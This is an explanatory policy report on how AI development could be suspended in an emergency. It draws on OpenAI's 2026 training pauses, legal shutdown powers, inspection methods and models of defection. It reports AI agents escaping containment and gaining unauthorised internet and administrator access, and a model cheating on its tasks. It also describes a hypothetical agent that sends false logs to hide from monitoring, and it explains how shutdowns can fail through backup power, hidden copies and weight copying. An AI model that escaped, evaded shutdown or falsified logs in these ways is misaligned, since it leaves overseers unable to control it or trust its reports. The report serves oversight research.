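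A halt to serving AI models would also tend to fail differently from a halt to training them. Stopping serving would anger millions of people on the first day, and every customer who moved to a non-participant would add to the pressure on governments to end the suspension early. The main risk would be open abandonment, because a developer could hardly sell a model to the public in secret. Stopping training would disturb few people outside the developers, so political pressure would build slowly, and the greater danger would be that the first developer to break the halt would do so secretly.

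A government that only wanted to stop any rival from getting ahead would therefore have little reason to cut off access to existing models. It might have to withdraw a public model if that model was the dangerous system, or if runaway copies depended on it for instructions. Withdrawing a single model, as Anthropic did in June, would be far less disruptive than shutting down every AI service, and most users could switch to something else in the meantime.

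## OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026

Without being ordered to, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in 2026, for about two weeks from late July and for up to eleven days from 20 September. Each pause came after OpenAI lost control of its own models and lasted about as long as an emergency suspension might, so the two pauses are the closest direct evidence of how a developer behaves in such an emergency.

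### The July pause and the slower pace that followed

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own security alert came on 19 July, and it discovered the link to Hugging Face the next day. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) puts the start of the first pause in late July but gives no exact day.

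OpenAI paused two kinds of work. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most capable models on research machines where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted version of this work, then decided job by job what could safely resume. The two-week pause was separate and applied to training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the newest models meant for release. OpenAI did not mention stopping pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so a large part of building new models may have continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

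OpenAI made the decision to pause itself, but it has not named the person or body that ordered it. By 21 July, it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls (OpenAI, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", digit.fyi reports. Because the public did not know about the pause, the company set no public condition for restarting. It later explained that it had used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. It also moved staff to security and safety work.

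The two-week stop had ended by 18 August, but OpenAI was still working more slowly than before it. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and remained so on 26 August, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Many jobs involving the Astra model were waiting to move to more secure machines, and OpenAI moved safety work first. The new monitoring also used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checked.

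The first pause therefore lasted two weeks for most of the affected training, but at least three and a half weeks for the largest run. A slower pace is easier for a developer to sustain than a full stop, but harder for a rival to check, because the rival would have to know the size of each run and not just whether one was under way.

### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. Under stronger controls that OpenAI had announced 33 days earlier, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. Staff saw the alert within about 20 minutes of the breach, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

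The pause that followed was broader than the first, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. Micah Carroll, a safety lead at OpenAI, wrote that "all inference" for these models remained stopped, which would also include staff using them without tools. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the services OpenAI sells to software developers were unaffected. OpenAI stopped much of its training and internal use but kept serving customers, so it avoided the lost sales that would make a complete shutdown expensive.

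This time OpenAI said that before restarting it would confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack the system again in tests. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Like the flu researchers' pause of 2012, this one was meant to last until a task was finished. But the flu researchers were waiting for governments to write rules, whereas OpenAI set its own test and decided whether it had passed. Its July repairs had also met its own standard, and they did not prevent the September escape.

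Before restarting, OpenAI barred internet access during training of its most capable models. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company did not restart the run that had caused the incident and planned a new one with additional training against such behaviour. On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power.

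The tests with AI agents show how hard it is to define suspended work. If the agents ran on the suspended models, OpenAI needed an exception to its own pause to lift it safely. An outsider monitoring the machines would have seen agents trying to escape both on the day of the incident and during the repairs, and could not easily have told which attempts OpenAI had authorised.

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use both resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted eleven days if it began on the day of the incident, 20 September. Condon, however, says OpenAI decided to halt development hours after it disclosed other incidents on 25 September, which would make the pause six days long. Carroll's statement that the models "remained" stopped suggests that at least part of the pause had already begun by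 then. OpenAI may have stopped some work on 20 September and extended the stop later in the week.

### When the public found out

OpenAI announced its stops and restarts at very different speeds.

| Event | Date | OpenAI makes it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
| First pause begins | Late July | 18 August | About 18 to 28 days |
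| First pause ends | First half of August | 18 August | About 4 to 14 days |
| A model in training gains internet access | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days |
| Second pause begins | Between 20 and 25 September | 25 September | Up to 5 days |
| Second pause ends | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

The delays for the first pause are ranges because its exact start date is unknown. They assume that it began between 21 and 31 July and lasted exactly fourteen days. For any start date in that range, the public heard about the pause only after it had ended. In September, OpenAI announced the second pause within days but took 22 days to announce the restart, twice as long as the pause itself.

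Suppose OpenAI had instead been taking part in a fourteen-day suspension that began on 20 September. Its restart on 1 October would have been a first breach, three days before the suspension ended on 4 October. If the other developers had relied on OpenAI's announcements, they would have learned of the breach 19 days after the suspension ended. They could still have responded if they had started far enough ahead or if the response window was longer than a month, but in a weakest-link suspension the news would have come much too late.

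OpenAI was under no agreement to report its restart, so the 22-day delay did not hide a violation. The company may have had a good reason to wait, because during its tests it found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and publicising the flaw before the program's maintainers released a fix would have helped attackers. But OpenAI could have announced the restart without mentioning Brotli. A duty to report within 24 hours would probably shorten the delay for honest participants, but a developer that meant to cheat would not report.

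Some outsiders may have known of the first pause before 18 August. By 29 July OpenAI was working with the security company CrowdStrike and with METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, although it had engaged all three to examine the July incident, not to supervise its training. Reuters names no evaluator or government that knew of the October restart before its announcement. On 22 October METR and Redwood published several weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but despite their unusual access to the company, they had not verified the fixes.

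OpenAI contacted governments mainly because its agents had reached their websites. It warned the American agencies involved in the summer's incidents. Australia learned only in September that an agent had bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics site in June, TechSpot reports. OpenAI notified these governments as owners of the affected systems, and they had no role in deciding when training could resume. A government that wanted to supervise a suspension would need to arrange separate access to information about developers' computing before an emergency began.

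The first pause also suggests that the record of past pauses may be incomplete. If OpenAI could stop training for two weeks without the public noticing, other developers may have done so too. Unreported pauses would probably include short technical stops that ended without trouble, so pausing may be more common and less dramatic than the known cases suggest.

### What rivals and governments did

No rival is known to have stopped its frontier training to match either pause. Anthropic came closest. It had also discovered that its models had escaped from test environments, and a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August found three such incidents. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Its most important training could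 continue, and it was responding to its own incidents, not to OpenAI's pause. Meta also disclosed that its models had breached outside systems during tests.

In September, Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development across the industry. TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A firm that pauses alone runs little risk of such a suit, but competitors might need legal protection before agreeing to pause together. The US government also did not plan to make the other firms follow. President Trump had just agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

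OpenAI therefore gave up to 25 days of work on its most capable models over the two pauses, although its rivals were free to continue. This is evidence against the view that no leading developer will stop unless all the others do. The lost time would matter most against a rival at the same level, such as Anthropic, but Anthropic was dealing with its own incidents and had slowed some of its work.

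OpenAI also had reasons to stop that its rivals would not share in many emergencies. Its agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, so continuing as before would have endangered its own systems. The Hugging Face attack had led to a Senate investigation, and another serious escape could have brought lawsuits or stricter laws. If a suspension followed an accident at one firm, that firm would have similar reasons to comply, but its competitors would have to stop work because of another firm's mistake and might believe that their own controls were better.

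The pauses are also weak evidence about cheating. Nobody has reported anyone at OpenAI secretly restarting suspended work, but only OpenAI could have noticed. The company could change the scope of each pause or end it whenever it chose, so even an early restart would not have broken a promise to anyone else. Two pauses by one firm are too few to estimate a hazard rate, and neither shows whether a developer would stay stopped after deciding that its own models were safe.

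### A request to pause cryptography research

Developers reacted differently when the request to stop came from outside. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

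On 5 December the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

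That objection is weaker for frontier training, which needs far more computing power than most researchers can obtain. Cryptography research is also harder to separate from other work, since a general model can attempt a mathematical problem without a special training run. The companies may have declined to pause partly because they thought a pause would achieve little. They may also have stopped some work without announcing it, as OpenAI did in July, so the joint statement does not prove that all the research continued.

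The NSA reportedly made a request rather than issuing an order, and that probably mattered as well. The companies chose their own measures in response, whereas in June Anthropic had obeyed a binding American order the same day, despite objecting to it. If governments relied on requests in an emergency, any developer that did not yet share their fear could respond similarly, and the first days of a suspension might be spent negotiating what to stop.

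## Where AI computing sits and how fast it can be stopped and restarted

A government that orders a suspension has to know where the machines are and who can switch them off. Most are in the United States. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. It bases these estimates on customs records and domestic chip production.

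Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Some leading developers own very little and rent instead. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google and Meta mostly use their own chips, so no outside provider could cut them off.

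Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing each leading developer used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figures are rough, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so an order to them alone would probably leave more than half running. Much of the rest does work that a suspension would not need to stop, such as choosing advertisements, but a developer could find replacement machines there.

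The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s and draws 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. The next four are Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, a Meta site and a Microsoft site. These five account for 28 percent of the power capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch tracks. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

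These figures are incomplete. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the 99 sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the listed sites are American, and Epoch warns that the many unlisted sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese systems as a lower bound. The ownership figures also exclude smuggled chips. Epoch's central estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total. Even at a well-documented site, outsiders may not know which developer is using the machines.

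### Why finished models are harder to stop

The concentration of AI computing helps much more in suspending training than in suspending the use of trained models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. A government looking for a large training run can start with a short list of sites, but a search for running copies would have to include any office, university or small data centre with suitable hardware.

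The smuggled chips illustrate how different the two searches are. In principle, 660,000 H100s could form six clusters of 100,000 chips, or more than 80,000 machines with eight chips each. Six large clusters would be hard to miss, while each of the 80,000 machines might be able to run a copy of a model. This compares only scale, since nobody knows how the smuggled chips are arranged.

A popular service still needs many large sites. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve roughly a billion people. A government could take the service offline by acting against a few cloud companies, but it could not be sure that the model had stopped running everywhere. Taking the service offline would be enough for a suspension meant to stop public use of a model, but not for a weakest-link suspension.

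Model weights are also easy to copy. Those of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. Training normally produces many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and regularly save checkpoints, snapshots from which they can resume the run. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem. A developer that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival.

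### From monitoring to cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines how American authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It orders the possible responses so that each is less precise and more costly than the one before.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
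|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | The developer, or the firm using the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its passwords and accounts | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
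| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator refuses or does not respond, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses machines abroad |

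The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the firms did not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be a court order, with cutting grid power as a weak fallback. To get the order, someone would first have to find the right machines, gather evidence and persuade a judge.

Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands money disguised as consulting fees. It also sends false logs to the firm, whose monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer cannot help, because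 the licence gave it no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

An obvious catastrophe might be easier to handle, since officials could quickly set aside legal obstacles. In the middle case, they might spend the first days arguing over whether anyone had lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could encourage such arguments by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown. They also accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other machines faster than officials can find it.

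Backup power could keep a data centre running even if the utility were lawfully ordered to disconnect it. On-site supplies kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. Most large sites have rows of diesel generators, and Epoch finds that operators often install enough to cover peak demand, though the largest AI sites increasingly have much less. Some of the largest AI sites also generate their own electricity. Abilene has natural gas turbines, and Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes dozens of temporary turbines that power SpaceXAI's expansion. Cutting the grid connection to such a site could have little effect.

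An operator willing to comply can switch off its own machines, so backup power matters mainly when the operator refuses or has lost control. Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy the logs investigators need to reconstruct what happened, and it would not recall messages or payments that an agent had already sent.

### Which laws contain a power to halt

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies written to govern AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop: one each from the European Union, California and Vietnam, and two each from China and South Korea. Perez classifies none of the seven as requiring a halt to a model's development. They cover systems in operation, services and products on the market, so none offers a clear basis for suspending training.

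The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure. A firm using such a system must suspend its use if the system appears dangerous, but no public authority can operate the stop button itself. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and a developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National regulators can order firms to correct or withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules. The longest deadline they can set is fifteen working days, which is longer than a fourteen-day suspension.

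South Korea's power is the broadest on paper. The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the law spreads the power across the whole government without creating an institution to use it. Vietnam's law assigns duties more completely. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can also require a temporary suspension.

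The Chinese rules mostly concern online content. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct violations, and since July 2026 providers of human-like chatbots have had to limit or stop their service when they discover a major security threat. California's rule is narrower still. A provider that learns a customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the model can keep running for everyone else.

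None of the forty documents provides a power over chips, the electricity supply or the servers that run AI agents. But Perez leaves out general laws, such as the export-control law the American government used in June 2026 for its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government might stretch another existing law in the same way to stop training, but a developer could challenge it, and the courts might not settle the matter within two weeks.

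A bill in Congress would fill part of this gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). It would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a defined incident. A developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill would not cover cloud companies, chips or electricity. It illustrates Colgan and colleagues' criticism that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and include too little about how to carry out the decision.

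New legal powers would not be enough where the technical means to stop a system are missing. Perez also analysed 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. Most cases where a stop was possible but absent lacked legal authority. In 30 of the 35 cases involving autonomous systems, the missing element was the technology. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and nearly all the others involved vehicles or robots, so this is weak evidence about a runaway model.

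### Voluntary and compelled stops

A developer that wants to stop can act within hours, as OpenAI did in September when its automatic shutdown failed. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. Such procedures would help with a single escaped agent, but a suspension lasting days would still depend on managers keeping the work stopped.

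Outsiders can easily miss a voluntary stop. Perez notes that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two interruptions that it had not announced at the time. In February it had rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model after finding that the model was cheating on its tasks, and in April it had frozen some of its training environments. The public also learned late about OpenAI's July pause.

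A compelled stop can be just as fast when the firm is willing to obey. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June order, according to a news report that Perez cites, and withdrew the models itself, so the government did not need to find a server or send anyone to a data centre. This speed does not predict what would happen if a firm refused, or if it did not know it had lost control, like the hacking company in the Brown example.

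Voluntary cooperation also works poorly when a stop depends on many firms. The Conficker computer worm began to spread in November 2008, and a coalition of security companies, internet registries and service providers worked to contain it. A participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Members would have left if it had tried. A few AI developers who share a fear might keep a promise to stop for fourteen days, but a search for running copies would involve hundreds of hosting firms, and some would ignore a request to help.

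Governments could combine the two approaches by asking the leading developers to stop and preparing binding orders for the owners of their machines. Perez proposes emergency powers over cloud operators and similar firms, with orders that expire after a short period unless the government shows again that they are necessary. Each order should state the conditions for resuming work. Perez adds that the firms would need a secure way to verify orders, or an impostor could use a false one to shut down a hospital's systems.

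### How soon defection could begin

The table gives the earliest time at which a developer could start doing suspended work again, assuming that its managers had decided to defect.

| Route | Earliest start | Kind of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an existing model internally | Minutes | Inferred | The model is finished and the developer already has machines that can run it |
| Restart a saved training run | Within hours | Inferred | Developers save checkpoints throughout training |
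| Rent other computing | Hours to days with an existing account, longer for a large cluster | Inferred | The leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing, but other customers may be using the rest |
| Move chips to another site | Weeks or months | Estimated | Epoch's estimate of the time between delivering chips and having them in operation |
| Build a new site | Just over one year to about 3.6 years | Measured for finished sites, estimated for others | Epoch's construction dates from satellite images and permits |

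The first three times matter most for a short suspension and have the weakest evidence. OpenAI's October restart does not show how fast a restart could be, because the company first spent days on repairs and tests that a defector could skip. The estimate for moving chips is probably too short, since Epoch's figure is for new hardware and a developer moving existing chips would first have to dismantle and transport them. The construction times come from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which describes Epoch's data.

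Within fourteen days, new work could begin only on machines that are already installed. Hidden construction and chip smuggling are serious problems for a long pause, but a short suspension could end before either mattered. Governments could therefore concentrate on known sites and the rental market. A temporary ban on large new rentals would be simple to explain, and a few cloud companies could apply it to much of the world's supply, though smaller providers and countries outside the suspension would still leave gaps.

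A training run that restarts on day two has at most twelve days to make progress and may not produce a useful model in that time. Using a finished model internally brings gains sooner, because staff can use it for research the same day.

### What inspectors could check within days

Electricity use is the quickest check, because utilities already meter large sites. Epoch estimates that the data centres it tracks use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so shutting down Colossus 2 completely would cut demand by roughly 750 to 1,000 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. Inspectors would also need readings from on-site generators, which a utility's meter may not cover. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine whether a data centre is operating. Its satellite images of cooling equipment are less useful, because they show how much computing a site could support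 rather than how much is running.

Power readings show how hard the machines are working but not what they are doing. The readings would be good evidence of a total shutdown, but not of a training halt that left the chips free to serve customers. They also would not reveal a small job at a large site.

Site visits could give a firmer answer. Barnett describes a last resort in which states power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. The chips would need no special equipment, but nobody could use them for lawful work, so their owners would bear the full cost of leaving them idle. Visiting all 99 sites on Epoch's list within a week would take about fourteen visits a day. That seems achievable if governments had chosen and cleared the inspectors beforehand, though the list covers only about half the world's AI computing. States might also refuse access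 to military data centres. Barnett points to the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections.

Network traffic could help reveal a training run that a developer has divided among several sites. The sites have to send each other large amounts of data, and Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for this pattern, though they might miss a careful operator. Traffic records would be of little help in detecting a model running on one machine that needs almost no outside connection.

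Staff may be the best source on what a busy data centre is doing. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government could interview many of them. California and Connecticut forbid AI developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These laws may not protect an engineer who reports a small, apparently harmless training job, so a suspension order would have to protect staff who report any breach. Ordinary incident reports would often be too slow, since California gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

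Resident evaluators would be faster because they would already know the company's systems. In his September call for a slowdown, Amodei proposed placing them inside developers, and Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement the same day. The evaluators' value in a suspension would depend on what they could see and whether they could report a breach to governments without the developer's permission.

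Other tools would have to be in place before the emergency. Chips that report their location could help governments find machines, but Barnett recommends this feature for the next generation of chips, so most chips already in use would lack it. Monitoring devices would distinguish training from serving or confirm that a chip was running only approved work. In 2026 these were still prototypes and demonstrations, and Barnett considers none ready to withstand an attack by a state. Cameras that detect tampering could support these devices, but engineers would have to install and test the cameras too.

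A more drastic proposal is to build a licence into each chip, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed it. Machines would then stop by default when a suspension began, without anyone visiting them. Perez points out that the result would depend on who controlled the renewals and what evidence they used. No law in the survey requires such chips, so a suspension in the near future would have to rely on meters, visits, cloud companies and people.

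### How the window could close

*The Closing Window* examines whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to do so. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take that ability away, involving hardware, the computing needed for training, the spread of dangerous models and political support. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, six would be difficult to reverse and four would be reversible.

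Better algorithms are one of the five. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slower rate, or fewer than 2,000 in one year at the faster rate. More sites could then train such a model, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters. Progress in distributed training would add to the problem by letting several small clusters do the work of a large one.

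Governments could also hardly undo the development of a dangerous model, especially after its weights are published or stolen. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses to an AI system that copies itself across the internet, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, for instance because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

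Political change could end the chance to stop AI computing while the technical means still existed. The public may come to depend on AI, and developers may gain enough money and influence to block restrictions. Rival states may refuse inspections, or a war between the United States and China could end the diplomacy that a joint stop requires.

The paper does not show how close any of this is. It assigns no probabilities, and Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how much hardware would have to spread before control became impossible. Epoch's figures are mixed, since the five largest owners increased their share of AI computing between early 2024 and late 2025 while the number of chips elsewhere kept growing. The definition of a dangerous model is also very broad, covering any model that could substantially help to develop a harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Leading developers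 already use their best models to help build the next ones, so by this definition part of the window may have closed.

Most of these changes are too slow to undermine a suspension after it has begun. Over fourteen days, algorithmic progress at Barnett's rates would reduce the computing needed for training by about 4 to 15 percent. Barnett thinks limits on research would be necessary only if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. The greater risk for a short suspension is that it would start too late, when too many sites could already run the dangerous model.

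Barnett recommends that governments keep track of AI chips, limit the spread of chip factories, pay for monitoring research, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and begin sharing information with rival states. A register of chips and a list of emergency contacts at each large site would be the most useful of these preparations for a fourteen-day suspension, since officials could use both on the first day. Barnett also wants small customers to rent computing from large cloud companies instead of buying chips. This would keep the hardware easy to find, but it would increase the power of some of the companies whose political influence Barnett counts among the obstacles to restraint.

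## Models of how long AI developers would hold back

Meters and inspectors can show that machines are off, but whether a developer keeps them off depends on what it could gain by restarting and what it expects its rivals to do. Gan models this choice for a long pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The paper does not discuss stops of a few weeks, but its equations can be used to estimate how much a cheater could gain in fourteen days.

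### How long a follower needs to catch up

The follower in Gan's model advances in two ways. It does its own research at speed *a*, and it copies ideas from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀, the follower catches up after

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months, where *u* = *δG*₀ / *a*.

Here *T*\* is the catch-up time, ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower has been keeping pace six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a halted leader, *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* is about 13 percent a month. If the gap is 100 points, the follower at first closes it at nearly 17 points a month, about 13 from copying and the rest from its own research. Near the end, when there is little left to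 copy, it gains little more than the 3 or 4 points a month from its own research.

Now suppose that both countries have agreed to pause and the follower secretly carries on. The leader will still be ahead when it restarts if

min{*D* + *ℓ*, *R*} < *T*_catch.

*D* is the detection lag, *ℓ* is the time the leader needs to restart after learning of the breach, and *R* is the time left in the agreed pause. *T*_catch is the time a follower needs to catch up if it starts cheating on that date. The left side is the shorter of two periods because the leader restarts either in response to the breach or when the pause ends, whichever comes first.

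Catch-up time shrinks during a pause even if everyone complies. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips and that computing doubles every six months. After two years the follower has 16 times as much computing, which in this model makes its own research four times as fast. The visible gap has not changed, but a follower that started cheating at that point would close it in 5.74 months instead of 12. If breaches took ten months to detect, one at the start of the pause would be discovered before the follower caught up, but one a year later would not.

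Rivals that rely less on copying catch up sooner, and their times also fall faster. The figures below are in months.

| Rival | Start of pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, mostly copying | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| Six months behind, own research only, just keeping pace | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| Six months behind, own research only, equal computing | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |
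| Level with the leader, needs a lead worth a year of early progress | 12.0 | 7.02 | 3.86 |

### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

Gan then asks how long the two countries would want to keep such an agreement. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

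Monitoring can deter cheating if it is likely enough to expose it in time. A country caught within the response window gets only the race payoff of 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught reaches about 32 percent, because a 32 percent chance of 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of 3.2 average 2.5, the payoff from cooperating. With a twelve-month window, this requires 0.0319 findings a month. A shorter window requires a higher rate, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing and will not spend more than that on monitoring. In Gan's example, that buys at most 0.0556 findings a month, which is enough only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this in month 18.9, after which the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

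How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Cooperation would last only until month 10.9 with either a two-month delay in restarting or computing that doubled every three months.

Several of the model's main inputs are judgements rather than measurements. Gan takes the six-month lead, the twelve-month catch-up time and the speed of progress from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which makes tentative proposals for American regulation and gives its figures for the speed of progress only as an example. Gan chose the cost of monitoring and the values that countries place on survival and control, and notes that no evidence guides the choice of those values. The model also fixes the leader's own window at twelve months. If that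 window shrinks as computing grows, the last date can move to month 12.4.

In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly kept advancing throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the halted leader. The leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because its research would be much faster once it restarted. Cheating would therefore be decisive only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for an attack. The shrinking window is a more robust result than the date, since it appears in every variant Gan tests that gives countries any time to respond.

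### What changes in fourteen days

In a fourteen-day suspension, neither *R* nor the left side of the condition can exceed 0.46 months, because the leader would restart on day fifteen whether or not it had detected anything. This limit is far below the twelve months in the main example and the 4.4 months for a rival with equal computing, so the leader would keep its lead even if its monitoring detected nothing.

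A follower that secretly broke the suspension for the full fourteen days would still close about 6 or 7 percent of its gap with the leader, or roughly two weeks of a six-month lead. This is more than the 4 percent found by dividing fourteen days by twelve months, because copying is fastest at the start. A rival with equal computing power would close about a tenth of the gap.

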